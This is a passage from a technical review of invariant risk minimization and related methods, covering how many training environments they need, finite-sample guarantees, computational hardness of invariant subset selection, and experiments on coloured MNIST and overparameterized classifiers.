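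The most serious case is a spurious feature whose relationship to $Y$ is the same in every training environment. Suppose the records also contain the dose of a second drug, $X_3 = Y + n'$, where $n'$ is standard normal noise independent of everything else. If every training hospital prescribes this drug in the same way, the predictor $(X_1 + X_3)/2$ has a risk of 0.5 in each of them and passes the test. IRM therefore selects it over $X_1$, even with a thousand training hospitals. In a new hospital where the coefficient of $Y$ in $X_3$ is $-1$ instead of 1, its risk is 3.5.

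The analyst also cannot create diverse environments by dividing up the data at will. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random subsets of one dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them gives no information about which predictor is invariant, while splitting on an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance. For instance, if we split patients by dose, the high-dose group contains the sicker patients at every level of exposure. The average severity given $X_1$ then differs between the groups, and IRM would discard the causal predictor.

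We can look for false solutions directly, because computing $g_k(b)$ does not require knowing $S$, $Z_1$ or $\varepsilon$. We can solve the invariance equations from many starting points and list all the nonzero solutions. If there are several, invariance alone does not identify the causal predictor, and we need data from another hospital, or knowledge about how the label arises, to choose between them.

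In simulations with 20 inputs, Arjovsky and colleagues used only three training environments, although the theorem requires 40 for $r = 1$. IRM recovered the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight settings, including those with a mixing matrix. The environments differed in their noise levels, as in the two-variable example above, so these simulations do not show that three environments are enough when coefficients change.

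### How many environments a classifier needs

The theorem gives no indication of what happens with too few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answer this for a classification model with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Given the label, the invariant features $z_c$ and the spurious features $z_e$ are independent and normal:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_k,\ \sigma_k^2 I)$$

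Only $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ differ between environments. The inputs are again a linear mixture of the features. Let $d_e$ be the number of spurious features and $E$ the number of training environments. The paper shows that, apart from degenerate cases, IRM finds the predictor that uses only the invariant features if and only if $E > d_e$.

When $E \leq d_e$ and the vectors $\mu_k$ are linearly independent, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a false predictor. They choose a direction $p$ for which $p^\top\mu_k$ is the same multiple of $\sigma_k^2$ in every environment. Such a direction exists because it solves $E$ linearly independent equations in $d_e$ unknowns. The feature $p^\top z_e$ then has the same relationship with the label in every training environment. Adding it to the invariant features gives a predictor that passes the test and has a lower risk than the right one.

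Suppose, for example, that X-rays carry two markers, and all features have variance 1. In one hospital, the first marker has mean $y$ and the second has mean 0, and in the other hospital these means are swapped. The markers' sum has mean $y$ and variance 2 in both hospitals, so it looks like a stable sign of disease. If the only real sign has mean $0.5y$ and the classes are equally common, the sum misclassifies 24% of patients and the real sign misclassifies 31%. In a new hospital where the first marker has mean $-y$ and the second has mean 0, the sum misclassifies 76%.

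Here the markers alone predict better than the real sign, and Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. When $E \leq d_e$, some predictor that uses only spurious features passes the test and has a lower error rate than the right predictor in every environment where those features are informative enough. In their numerical examples, this remained possible until the number of environments reached roughly $d_e - d_c$, where $d_c$ is the number of invariant features.

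Rosenfeld and colleagues also criticize the number of environments required by the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues. This number grows with the number of observed inputs, so it would be enormous for images, even if a few latent variables determine all the pixels. It also depends on the rank of the representation, but the IRM objective does not ensure a high rank. The result by Rosenfeld and colleagues requires only six environments, whatever the rank, when five invariant and five spurious features are mixed into ten inputs.

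Their threshold of $d_e + 1$ environments is correct when the spurious features are equally noisy in every environment. A fixed readout then requires the spurious part of the prediction to have the same mean, for a given label, in all environments. If the environments' means are in general position, this forces the weights on the spurious features to be zero. When the noise levels differ, one more environment may be necessary, even in non-degenerate cases.

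For example, let $z_c$ be a single feature with mean $y$ and variance 1. Let the single spurious feature have mean $y$ and variance 1 in one environment, and mean $2y$ and variance 3 in the other. Here $E = 2$ and $d_e = 1$, so IRM should succeed. But consider the feature

$$f = (1 + \sqrt2)\,z_c + z_e$$

$f$ has mean $(2+\sqrt2)\,y$ and variance $2(2+\sqrt2)$ in the first environment, and mean $(3+\sqrt2)\,y$ and variance $2(3+\sqrt2)$ in the second. The best weight on a feature with mean $my$ and variance $s^2$ is $2m/s^2$, which is 1 in both environments. With equally common classes, $f$ misclassifies 9.6% of examples in the first environment and 6.9% in the second, while $z_c$ alone misclassifies 15.9%. IRM therefore chooses a predictor that uses the spurious feature. As in the running example, two environments are too few for one spurious feature, and a third generally rules out such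 a predictor.

A stricter test would need only these two environments. Within each class, the variance of a prediction is a constant plus $\sigma_k^2$ times the squared size of its weights on the spurious features. If $\sigma_k$ differs between two environments, requiring this variance to be equal in both forces all those weights to zero, however many spurious features there are. The test relies on a stronger assumption, that the invariant features have the same variance within each class in every environment.

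### Conditioning on the label instead

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) requires the average prediction given the label to be the same in every environment, whereas IRM requires this of the average label given the prediction. In practice, Huh and Baidya use a simpler condition, that $\mathbb{E}_k[f(X)\,Y]$ is the same in all training environments. This follows from their original condition when the label's distribution does not change between environments.

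For a linear predictor, this condition is linear in the weights, so it does not produce ellipses that intersect at several points. Huh and Baidya prove that it removes all spurious features if there are more training environments than spurious features and the vectors $\mathbb{E}_k[z_eY]$ are in general position. This result does not require normally distributed features or binary labels.

In the running example, $\mathbb{E}_a[f(X)Y] = b_1 + 2ab_2$. If this expectation is the same for two different values of $a$, then $b_2 = 0$, and minimizing the training loss gives $(b_1, b_2) = (1,0)$. The false predictor fails this condition because its expectation is 0.5 in one training environment and 1.5 in the other.

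The method needs both the label and the invariant features to have the same distribution in every environment. IRM does not need this, and hospitals often treat different populations. Suppose exposures vary more in the hospital with $a = 2$, so that $X_1$ has variance 4 there and 1 in the hospital with $a = 1$. The causal predictor then has $\mathbb{E}[X_1Y] = 4$ in one hospital and 1 in the other, so the method rejects it. The condition becomes $b_1 + 2b_2 = 4b_1 + 10b_2$, and every nonzero predictor that satisfies it uses the dose.

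Huh and Baidya also show that IRM's equations are hard to solve in practice. In an example with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments, the two ellipses meet at the right predictor, the zero predictor and two false predictors. One of the false ones has a lower training loss than the right one. When they ran gradient descent on the penalized version of IRM, the result depended on the starting point, and most runs did not reach the right predictor. Their own method has a single minimum and reached it from every starting point.

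### When the inputs are the causal variables

If each input is a variable in the structural model, we can search over subsets of inputs instead of all linear combinations. There are infinitely many linear combinations, and some may pass the invariance test in two environments by coincidence. This is less likely with subsets because there are only finitely many.

In the running example with two hospitals, $a = 1$ and $a = 2$, regressing severity on the dose alone gives slopes of $2/3$ and $4/9$. Regressing on both inputs gives coefficients $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.2, 0.4)$. The only subsets with matching coefficients are $X_1$ alone and the empty set, so two hospitals suffice. The false predictor $(-0.5, 0.5)$ does not appear, because it is not the best regression on both inputs in either hospital.

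The slopes can still coincide for special values of $a$. If $a$ is 0.5 in one hospital and 1 in the other, the slope on the dose alone is $2/3$ in both. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which the cause alone and the effect alone both pass. The slope on the effect is 0.4 in both environments, but its error variances are 0.8 and 0.2, while the cause has an error variance of 0.5 in both, so comparing whole distributions would again rule out the false subset.

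Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes which subsets pass when one compares the whole distribution of the label given the inputs. The theorem assumes a structural model with independent noise terms and makes three further assumptions:

- No environment changes the equation for the label.
- Every subset that contains an effect of the label, direct or indirect, gives a different distribution of the label in at least two environments.
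- The same is true of every subset that leaves out a direct cause.

The invariant subsets are then exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no effects. The direct causes are the smallest invariant subset, but usually not the only one. If $X_4$ is an unrelated measurement, for example, then $X_1$ and $X_4$ together are also an invariant subset. With unlimited data, all invariant subsets predict equally well, because the extra inputs in the larger ones add no information about the label once we know its direct causes.

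The third assumption fails in the running example. Severity has a variance of 2 in every hospital, so its distribution never changes and the empty set is invariant. The smallest invariant subset is therefore empty, and invariant causal prediction would return no inputs, even though $X_1$ is a good invariant predictor. Adding a hospital where the exposure has variance 4 would fix this, because severity would have variance 5 there.

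For prediction, it is therefore better to choose the invariant subset with the lowest training loss than the smallest one. For finding causes, it is safer to keep only the inputs that all the invariant subsets share, as invariant causal prediction does. The first assumption alone guarantees that these inputs are direct causes, although the subsets may share none. The invariance test also has to work on limited data, which is difficult. Two natural test designs that Patel tried rejected truly invariant subsets 49% and 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

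### Finding the invariant subset

Gu and colleagues describe environment invariant linear least squares, a method by Fan and colleagues (2024) that aims to select the right subset of inputs for prediction. It adds a penalty to the pooled squared error when the selected inputs have different best coefficients in different environments. With enough data, it finds the causal coefficients if every subset that contains a harmful spurious input has different best coefficients in at least two environments. A spurious input is harmful if it is correlated with the label noise on average over the environments.

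This condition holds for $a = 1$ and $a = 2$, so the method would find $(1, 0)$ from two hospitals. It fails for $a = 0.5$ and $a = 1$, where the dose alone passes. Unlike the theorem on linear general position, the condition does not require the number of environments to grow with the number of inputs.

The drawback is that the guarantee holds only for the best solution overall, and the time needed to find that solution grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as with invariant causal prediction. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets.

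Gu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general, unless P = NP. They consider the simpler problem of deciding whether some subset of inputs has the same nonzero best coefficients in two environments whose covariances are known exactly. They show that even this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

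The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into this one. A 3SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "$v_1$ is true or $v_2$ is false or $v_3$ is true", and the question is whether some assignment of values to the variables satisfies them all. For any such list, Gu and colleagues construct two covariance structures whose invariant subsets correspond one-to-one to the satisfying assignments. Finding an invariant subset is therefore at least as hard as finding a satisfying assignment.

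Gu and colleagues prove that the problem remains hard (in a slightly weaker technical sense) even when the condition of Fan and colleagues holds, so the difficulty is not limited to cases where several subsets pass and the right answer is ambiguous. The problem also remains hard when each input is correlated with only a few others, and when all the subsets that fail do so by a wide margin. More data would not help, since the covariances are already known exactly.

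Ordinary variable selection is also hard in the worst case, but the lasso, a fast approximation, still predicts reasonably well under mild conditions. Gu and colleagues show that invariance in general has no such approximation if P ≠ NP, because the error of any fast algorithm can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the data grow.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the covariances that Gu and colleagues construct may not resemble those of real hospitals. With a dozen inputs, trying every subset is easy. The theorem is also about subsets of inputs, so it does not directly apply to IRM's search over linear combinations. That search is difficult for a different reason, since its result can depend on the starting point, as shown earlier.

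For larger problems, Gu and colleagues propose a compromise that penalizes each input separately:

$$\min_b\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_k(b) + \gamma \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\,|b_j|$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, and the weight $w_j$ is a bound on how much predictions vary between environments when input $j$ is included. The method calculates the weights in advance, using as much computation as the analyst chooses. With $\gamma = 0$ the result is ERM. With a large $\gamma$ it is the causal predictor, if the weights are accurate enough to separate the spurious inputs from the causes. A small amount of computation gives this accuracy when the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, but the analyst does not know in advance whether they do.

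Intermediate values of $\gamma$ keep part of the weight on spurious inputs. As with anchor regression, they suit an analyst who expects only limited differences between new environments and the training data.

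## Estimating the invariant predictor from finite data

The calculations so far used exact averages, but a real hospital has data on only a limited number of patients. ERM only requires estimating an average loss, while IRM also requires deciding whether certain averages are exactly zero. Suppose we have data from three hospitals of the running example. The sample version of each invariance equation is still an ellipse through $(0,0)$, but sampling errors shift the ellipses, so they no longer share a point near $(1,0)$. If we required exact invariance, the only predictor left would be the one that always outputs 0.

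### Slack in the constraint

Ahuja and colleagues therefore allow a small violation. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of the training data that comes from environment $k$, and let

$$J(\Phi) = \sum_{k} \pi_k \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R_k(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2$$

This is the IRMv1 penalty, averaged over environments. Their version of IRM chooses the predictor with the lowest average training loss among those with $J(\Phi) \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is the slack. A larger penalty weight $\lambda$ in IRMv1 corresponds to a smaller slack.

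In the running example, with equal amounts of data from $a = 0$, $a = 1$ and $a = 2$, the ERM solution is $(0.7, 0.3)$ and has $J = 0.115$, so any slack above $0.115$ leaves it unchanged.

| Slack $\tau$ | Matching weight $\lambda$ | Predictor $(b_1, b_2)$ | Average training risk | Risk at $a=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.115 or more | 0 | $(0.70, 0.30)$ | 0.70 | 2.14 |
| 0.01 | 4.4 | $(0.92, 0.14)$ | 0.79 | 1.36 |
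| 0.0001 | 170 | $(0.99, 0.04)$ | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| 0 | no finite value | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |

Near $(1,0)$, the smallest possible penalty for a given weight on the dose is roughly proportional to the fourth power of that weight. To make the weight ten times smaller, we have to make the slack about ten thousand times smaller. The weight shrinks this slowly because $X_1$ and $e$ have the same variance in the example. If their variances differed, the penalty would grow with the square of the weight.

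### Why the penalty needs pairs of examples

To use the constraint, we have to estimate $J$, which contains squared averages. The obvious estimate averages the derivatives over a hospital's patients and squares the result. This estimate is too high on average because random errors in the average do not cancel after squaring.

For the predictor $X_1$, the derivative of one patient's loss is $-2eX_1$, which has mean 0 and variance 4. The true penalty is 0, but with 100 patients the square of the average derivative has an expected value of $4/100 = 0.04$. An analyst who allows a slack of 0.01 would usually reject the right predictor.

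Ahuja and colleagues avoid this bias by pairing patients. If $A$ and $B$ are independent and have the same distribution, then $\mathbb{E}[AB] = \mathbb{E}[A]^2$. They split each environment's data into pairs, multiply the two derivatives in each pair, and average the products. No two products share a patient, so the products are independent. This allows the use of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value.

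The estimate is convenient for proofs but noisy. In the example with 100 patients, the average of the 50 products has a standard deviation of 0.57. Keeping the squared average and subtracting an estimate of its bias gives a standard deviation about a tenth as large. Ahuja and colleagues note that other estimators are possible and say they chose theirs because standard inequalities apply to it.

### Covariate shift: similar amounts of data

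The bounds use a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate predictors. Let $L$ be the largest possible loss on a single example and $L'$ the largest possible size of the derivative. If ERM is to have a risk within $\nu$ of the best candidate's with probability at least $1-\delta$, a standard result says that the following number of examples is enough:

$$N > \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

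Under covariate shift, if the average label given all the inputs is one of the candidates, it is the target of both ERM and IRM. For IRM, Ahuja and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

$$N > \max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\,\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\ \ \frac{16L'^4}{\tau^2}\,\log\frac{4}{\delta}\right\}$$

(The main text has $2/\delta$ in the last logarithm, but the proof gives $4/\delta$.) The second term ensures that the constraint does not exclude the right predictor. It does not depend on the number of candidates, because only that one predictor has to satisfy the constraint.

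For example, with a million candidates, $L = L' = 1$, $\nu = \tau = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 1.40 million examples for ERM and 1.46 million for IRM. That many examples are sufficient but may be far more than necessary, so the comparison between the bounds matters more than their absolute size.

When the inputs include spurious features, the two methods have different targets. Ahuja and colleagues have a general result for this case that makes no assumption about how the data arise. It guarantees that, with enough examples, the sample version of IRM selects from the same set of predictors as the exact version. The number of examples needed grows with $1/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest gap between the slack and any candidate's penalty. If one candidate's penalty is very close to the slack, deciding whether it passes takes a lot of data. The result doesn't cover performance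 in new environments, which requires a structural model to analyze.

### The guarantee with confounders or anti-causal inputs

The main theorem, Proposition 5, applies to the linear model with a mixing matrix from the previous section, where $b^*$ is the causal predictor. It uses squared error and adds the following assumptions to those of the model:

- The label depends on the latent causes ($\gamma \neq 0$), and its noise has the same variance in every environment.
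- The noise, the latent variables and the mixing matrix are bounded.
- Every environment supplies at least a share $\pi_{\min} > 0$ of the data, and no input is an exact linear combination of the others in any environment.
- The candidates are a finite set of linear predictors that includes $b^*$, and each satisfies $\omega < \|b\|^2 < \Omega$ for some $\omega > 0$.
- Let $Q(b)$ be the matrix whose columns are the vectors $g_k(b)$ of the previous section. For every $b$ with $\|b - b^*\|^2 \ge \tau$, the smallest eigenvalue of $Q(b)Q(b)^\top$ is at least $1/(4\pi_{\min}\omega)$.

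The last assumption is a stronger form of linear general position. It requires the training environments to differ by a minimum amount in every direction, because with finite data we cannot detect arbitrarily small differences.

Under these assumptions, suppose we run IRM with a slack of $\tau/2$, where $\tau < 1$, on

$$N > \frac{16L'^4}{\tau^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the result $\hat b$ satisfies $\|\hat b - b^*\| \le \sqrt{\tau}$. With the numbers used above, this takes 2.8 million examples.

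The first step of the proof is to show that the estimated penalty of every candidate is within $\tau/2$ of its true value. There are $N/2$ pairs, and each product lies between $-L'^2$ and $L'^2$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a larger error is at most $2\exp(-N\tau^2/16L'^4)$ for one candidate, so the probability that at least one candidate has a larger error is at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ times that. The bound on $N$ makes this at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor that passes the sample test has a true penalty of at most $\tau$, and $b^*$ passes.

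The second step is to show that predictors far from $b^*$ have large penalties. The derivative for environment $k$ is $2\,b^\top g_k(b)$. If $\|b - b^*\|^2 \ge \tau$, it follows that

$$J(b) \;\ge\; 4\pi_{\min}\,\|b^\top Q(b)\|^2 \;\ge\; 4\pi_{\min}\cdot\frac{1}{4\pi_{\min}\,\omega}\,\|b\|^2 \;=\; \frac{\|b\|^2}{\omega} \;>\; 1$$

Since $\tau < 1$, such a predictor cannot pass. The lower bound on the norm is needed because the zero predictor has a penalty of 0 and would otherwise always pass.

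Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in this proof in an earlier version of the paper. Ahuja and colleagues published a correction and said that their main findings had not changed. In the corrected version, the main text gives the eigenvalue bound as $1/(4\pi_{\min})$, but the proof uses $1/(4\pi_{\min}\omega)$. With the bound in the main text, the argument works only if $\tau \le \omega$.

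The corrected assumption also limits how precise the guarantee can be. It implies that the penalty exceeds 1 for every candidate at least $\sqrt\tau$ from $b^*$. The penalty is continuous and equals 0 at $b^*$, so it is below 1 close to $b^*$. For given environments and units of measurement, the assumption therefore fails once $\tau$ is small enough, so the theorem does not show that IRM converges to $b^*$ as the data from a fixed set of environments grow without limit.

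In the running example, the assumption fails for any slack below 1. At $(2,0)$, at distance 1 from $(1,0)$, the vectors $g_k$ all lie on one line, so the smallest eigenvalue is 0. The ERM solution also has a penalty of only 0.115, although its distance from $(1,0)$ is 0.42. IRM still approaches $(1,0)$ in this example as the slack shrinks, so the assumption is not necessary for this convergence.

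More data do not remove ERM's bias. The gradient of the average risk at $b^*$ is $-2\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathbb{E}_k[X\varepsilon]$, so $b^*$ can be the ERM solution only if this sum is zero. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if the noise is correlated with the inputs in at least one environment, the sum is almost never zero for randomly chosen shares $\pi_k$. In the running example, the sum is zero only if $a$ averages to zero over the training data.

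The guarantee also extends to infinitely many linear predictors if the number of examples grows slightly faster than the number of inputs. Ahuja and colleagues could not extend it to the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers.

### Four versions of coloured MNIST

In 2020, Ahuja and colleagues compared the two methods on four variants of coloured MNIST, a benchmark that Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST handwritten digits. Each image is coloured red or green, and the label indicates whether the digit is 5 or higher. The link between colour and label is similar in the two training environments and roughly reversed in the third environment, which is used for testing.

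In the anti-causal variant, the experimenters first flip 25% of the labels at random. The colour then agrees with the final label in 90% of the images in one training set, 80% in the other and 10% in the test set.

The confounded variant has the same label noise, but the colour depends on whether the label was flipped. The colour indicates this correctly for 90% and 80% of the images in the two training environments and for 10% of the test images. Since both classes are about equally common, the colour alone is almost useless for predicting the label. A network can use it only together with the shape, by reversing its shape-based prediction when the colour indicates a flipped label.

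In the hybrid variant, the colour follows the anti-causal rule for 80% of the images and the confounded rule for the rest. In the covariate-shift variant, the labels are always correct. The experimenters colour the images at random and then keep mostly those whose colour matches the label, except in the test environment, where they keep mostly those whose colour does not match.

| Variant | ERM test error (%) | IRM test error (%) | Error with perfect digit recognition (%) |
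|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 8.15 | 9.62 | 0 |
| Anti-causal | 71.96 | 32.78 | 25 |
| Confounded | 67.62 | 44.92 | 25 |
| Hybrid | 59.70 | 32.80 | 25 |

These are averages over ten runs with 60,000 images. The standard errors are below 1 point, except for IRM in the anti-causal variant (2.7 points). In the three variants with label noise, a predictor that recognises every digit and ignores the colour is wrong 25% of the time. IRM's error rate was about 8 points higher than this in the anti-causal and hybrid variants and 20 points higher in the confounded one, where it did only slightly better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that IRM may need more data when a confounder causes the spurious correlations.

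IRM's advantage appeared only with large datasets. In the anti-causal variant, its error was 77% with 1,000 images, 75% with 5,000, 60% with 10,000 and 50% with 30,000, while ERM's error stayed between 70% and 78%. Under covariate shift, neither method was consistently better.

### Regressions with ten inputs

The same paper compares the methods on linear regressions with five causes and five other inputs, using two training environments with different noise levels. The table gives the squared distance between the estimated weights and the ideal ones, averaged over 25 runs.

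| Variant | ERM, 50 examples | IRM, 50 examples | ERM, 2,000 examples | IRM, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Confounded | 1.48 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Anti-causal | 1.57 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Hybrid | 1.81 | 1.13 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

In the confounded variant, IRM was much better than ERM with 50 examples, but its advantage disappeared by 500. ERM's bias is small in this variant, so most of its error with 50 examples was sampling error, which more data removes. IRM's lead at 50 examples is therefore not evidence that it had found the invariant relationship. In the anti-causal variant, ERM's error hardly fell after 500 examples, as the theory predicts for a biased method, but IRM's error also levelled off, at about 0.54.

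None of these experiments tests the theorem directly. With ten inputs, linear general position requires at least 20 training environments, but the regressions used only two. The classifiers also had only two environments and used a nonlinear network and a loss that the theorem does not cover.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The usual way to choose a setting such as $\lambda$ is to hold back part of the training data and pick the value with the lowest loss on it. When the held-back data come from the training environments, this favors values that enforce invariance less. In the running example, the average training risk rises from 0.70 to 1 as $\lambda$ increases, so one would choose $\lambda = 0$, which is ERM.

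Ahuja and colleagues used this procedure in both sets of experiments, holding back a fifth of the data. For coloured MNIST, they tried only penalty weights between 10,000 and 100,000, which excluded ERM. For the regressions, they tried 0 and five values up to 0.1. These small penalties may be one reason why IRM remained far from the ideal weights. In the running example, even a penalty weight of 4.4 leaves almost half of ERM's weight on the dose.

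A better test is to hold out a whole environment, but the result depends on how we combine the risks. Suppose we leave out each of the hospitals $a = 0, 1, 2$ in turn and fit ERM to the other two. Its risks in the omitted hospitals are 1.52, 0.63 and 0.45, with an average of 0.86. The invariant predictor has a risk of 1 in each. ERM has the lower average risk but the higher worst-case risk, so an analyst who wants worst-case protection should compare the highest risks.

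IRM's dependence on the starting point, described in the previous section, arises because the penalty is not convex, even for linear models. Suppose exposure is the only input and the predictor is $bX_1$. The IRMv1 objective for each hospital is then

$$1 + (1-b)^2 + 4\lambda\, b^2(1-b)^2$$

The penalty is zero at $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ and peaks between them. For $\lambda > 2$, the penalized risk has two minima, one at $b = 1$ and another below $b = 0.25$. With $\lambda = 10$, gradient descent from $b = 0$ stops at $b = 0.026$, where the predictor explains almost nothing. One remedy is to train with a small penalty first, so that the weights are far from zero when the penalty becomes large. For coloured MNIST, Ahuja and colleagues followed the original IRM experiments and imposed the large penalty only after 190 steps.

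Before tuning IRM, it helps to check whether the data contain spurious features for it to remove. Ahuja and colleagues suggest fitting ERM separately in each environment, because models that disagree strongly probably rely on spurious features. Ahuja and colleagues also point out that the values of the causal features must overlap between environments. If photographs and sketches of birds share no feature values, the data cannot show whether a given value has the same average label in both.

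### An equilibrium between environments

In *Linear Regression Games*, Ahuja and colleagues avoid the non-convex penalty by treating two training environments as players in a game. Each environment $k$ has its own weights $w_k$, and the predictor uses the sum $w_1 + w_2$. The procedure alternates between the environments, adjusting one environment's weights to minimize its risk while holding the other's fixed. Each step is a least-squares problem with limits on the weights. At an equilibrium, changing only one environment's weights within these limits cannot lower that environment's risk.

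Without limits on the weights, an equilibrium exists only if the best predictor is the same in both environments. Otherwise each environment keeps undoing the other's changes. Ahuja and colleagues therefore restrict each weight to the range from $-W$ to $W$, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

In the confounded version of the running example, where $X_2 = ce + n$, the best weight on $X_2$ is 0.5 at $c = 1$ and 0.4 at $c = 2$. The first environment keeps raising its weight and the second keeps lowering its own, until the first reaches the limit $W$. The second then settles at $0.4 - W$, so the two weights sum to 0.4. If the environments instead have $c = 1$ and $c = -2$, the best weights are 0.5 and $-0.4$. The environments' own weights then end at opposite limits and sum to 0.

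In general, the equilibrium weight on an input is 0 if the two environments' best weights have opposite signs, and otherwise it equals whichever best weight is closer to zero. Ahuja and colleagues prove this when the inputs have mean zero, the best weights lie within the limits, and every input whose best weight differs between environments is uncorrelated with all the other inputs. Taking turns reaches the equilibrium after at most $2W/\Delta$ turns per environment, where $\Delta$ is the smallest nonzero difference between the best weights.

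For linear models with confounded but no anti-causal inputs, they conclude that for almost every mixture of the two environments, the equilibrium weights are closer to the ideal weights than the ERM weights are. This result also requires the confounder to affect the spurious inputs through an orthogonal matrix, which keeps those inputs uncorrelated. The improvement can be small. With equal data from $c = 1$ and $c = 2$, ERM gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.43 and the game gives it 0.4. If all the spurious weights have opposite signs in the two environments, the game recovers the ideal predictor exactly.

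The proof does not cover anti-causal inputs, which are correlated with the causes, and with such inputs the game can do worse than ERM. In the running example with $a = 1$ and $a = 2$, the only equilibrium is $(0.2, 0.4)$, the best fit to the second hospital. Its risk at $a = -1$ is 3.56, compared with 3.12 for ERM.

The paper nevertheless reports good results for anti-causal inputs. In the simulation mentioned earlier, which had one cause and one effect of the label as inputs, ERM learned the weights $(0.34, 0.67)$, IRM learned $(0.63, 0.44)$ and the game learned $(0.95, 0.05)$. The choice of environments helps to explain this, because the label noise in one of them had a variance of only 0.04, so the cause alone predicted the label almost perfectly there. If the effect is $X_2 = Y + n$, the best weights in that environment are $(0.96, 0.04)$, which are close to the game's. With ten inputs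 and more than 400 examples, the game either beat ERM, IRM and invariant causal prediction or came close to the best of them.

### Models that fit their training data perfectly

The 2020 experiments used linear models and a small network. Later work found that invariance penalties often stop working in models with enough parameters to fit every training example. With squared error, this happens because a model that predicts every training label exactly has zero errors, which makes the IRMv1 penalty zero whatever features the model uses.

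Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that the problem is not specific to one penalty. They study classifiers with labels $y = \pm 1$ and inputs

$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta_k\,\mu_s + \text{noise}$$

The direction $\mu_c$ carries the invariant signal and $\mu_s$ the spurious one. Only $\theta_k$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$, differs between environments. There are two training environments, and the inputs have many more dimensions than there are examples. The theorem states that for suitable signal strengths, noise and dimension, any method that separates the training data with a positive margin (every example is on the correct side of the boundary by at least some minimum distance) has a worst-case error of at least 50%, with probability at least 99%. In the same setting, another method achieves an error as low as desired.

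Suppose $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0$. A linear classifier learned from the data is essentially a weighted sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. In high dimensions, the noise in different examples points in nearly perpendicular directions, so an example is classified with a clear margin only if its weight is positive. Every example from the first environment also adds a little of $\mu_s$ to the sum. The weights of these examples would have to add up to zero to remove $\mu_s$, which is impossible if they are all positive.

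A classifier along $\mu_c$ would be invariant and fit all the training data. But many other classifiers also fit the data perfectly, and we cannot tell from the data which one lies along $\mu_c$.

The method that succeeds first uses half the data to fit a separate classifier in each environment. It then uses the other half to choose just two weights, $v_1$ and $v_2$, for combining these classifiers, and requires positive examples to have the same average score in both environments. With enough data, this forces $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 = 0$, so the spurious parts cancel. For $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$, the combination is proportional to the second classifier minus half the first. With only two weights to choose, the method cannot memorize the second half of the data, so the invariance test remains informative.

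Wald and colleagues ran simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. When the inputs had few dimensions, IRM and four other methods were more robust than ERM. As the number of dimensions grew, all five began to fit the training data perfectly and lost this advantage. IRM's results became almost identical to ERM's, while the two-stage method remained robust.

Wald and colleagues found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They penalized the classifier for missing a larger share of positive examples on one background than on the other. The penalty reduced this gap when the model had fewer than about 1,000 features. Beyond that point, the model could fit the training data perfectly and the penalty had no effect. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by about 20% on average, regardless of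 the number of features.

Memorization may also explain why IRM failed on coloured MNIST with little data. Ahuja and colleagues trained it for 1,000 steps, each on 512 images. That is fewer than ten passes through a dataset of 60,000 images, but several hundred passes through one of 1,000.

### Examples per environment and number of environments

The bounds of Ahuja and colleagues count the total number of examples. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, asks how many examples each environment must supply when ERM trains a classifier on data from $E$ environments. The proposed criterion for an average excess loss of at most $\epsilon$ has the form

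$$n \ge \frac{A}{\epsilon^2 E} + \frac{B}{\epsilon}$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on the loss, the complexity of the classifier and how clearly the inputs determine the label. More environments reduce the first term, but the second is a floor that remains however many there are.

The derivation drops a positive term at the end, so the number its bound requires can be up to twice as large. More seriously, it assumes that one classifier fitted to the pooled data has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each environment, when fitting them separately can only lower the loss. In the running example with $a = 1$ and $a = 2$, ERM has risks of 0.56 and 0.24, while separate predictors have 0.50 and 0.20, and more data does not close this gap. Zheng's criterion is therefore unsafe when environments need different predictors, as they do with spurious features.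 Under covariate shift, the bounds given earlier depend only on the total number of examples, with no minimum for each environment.

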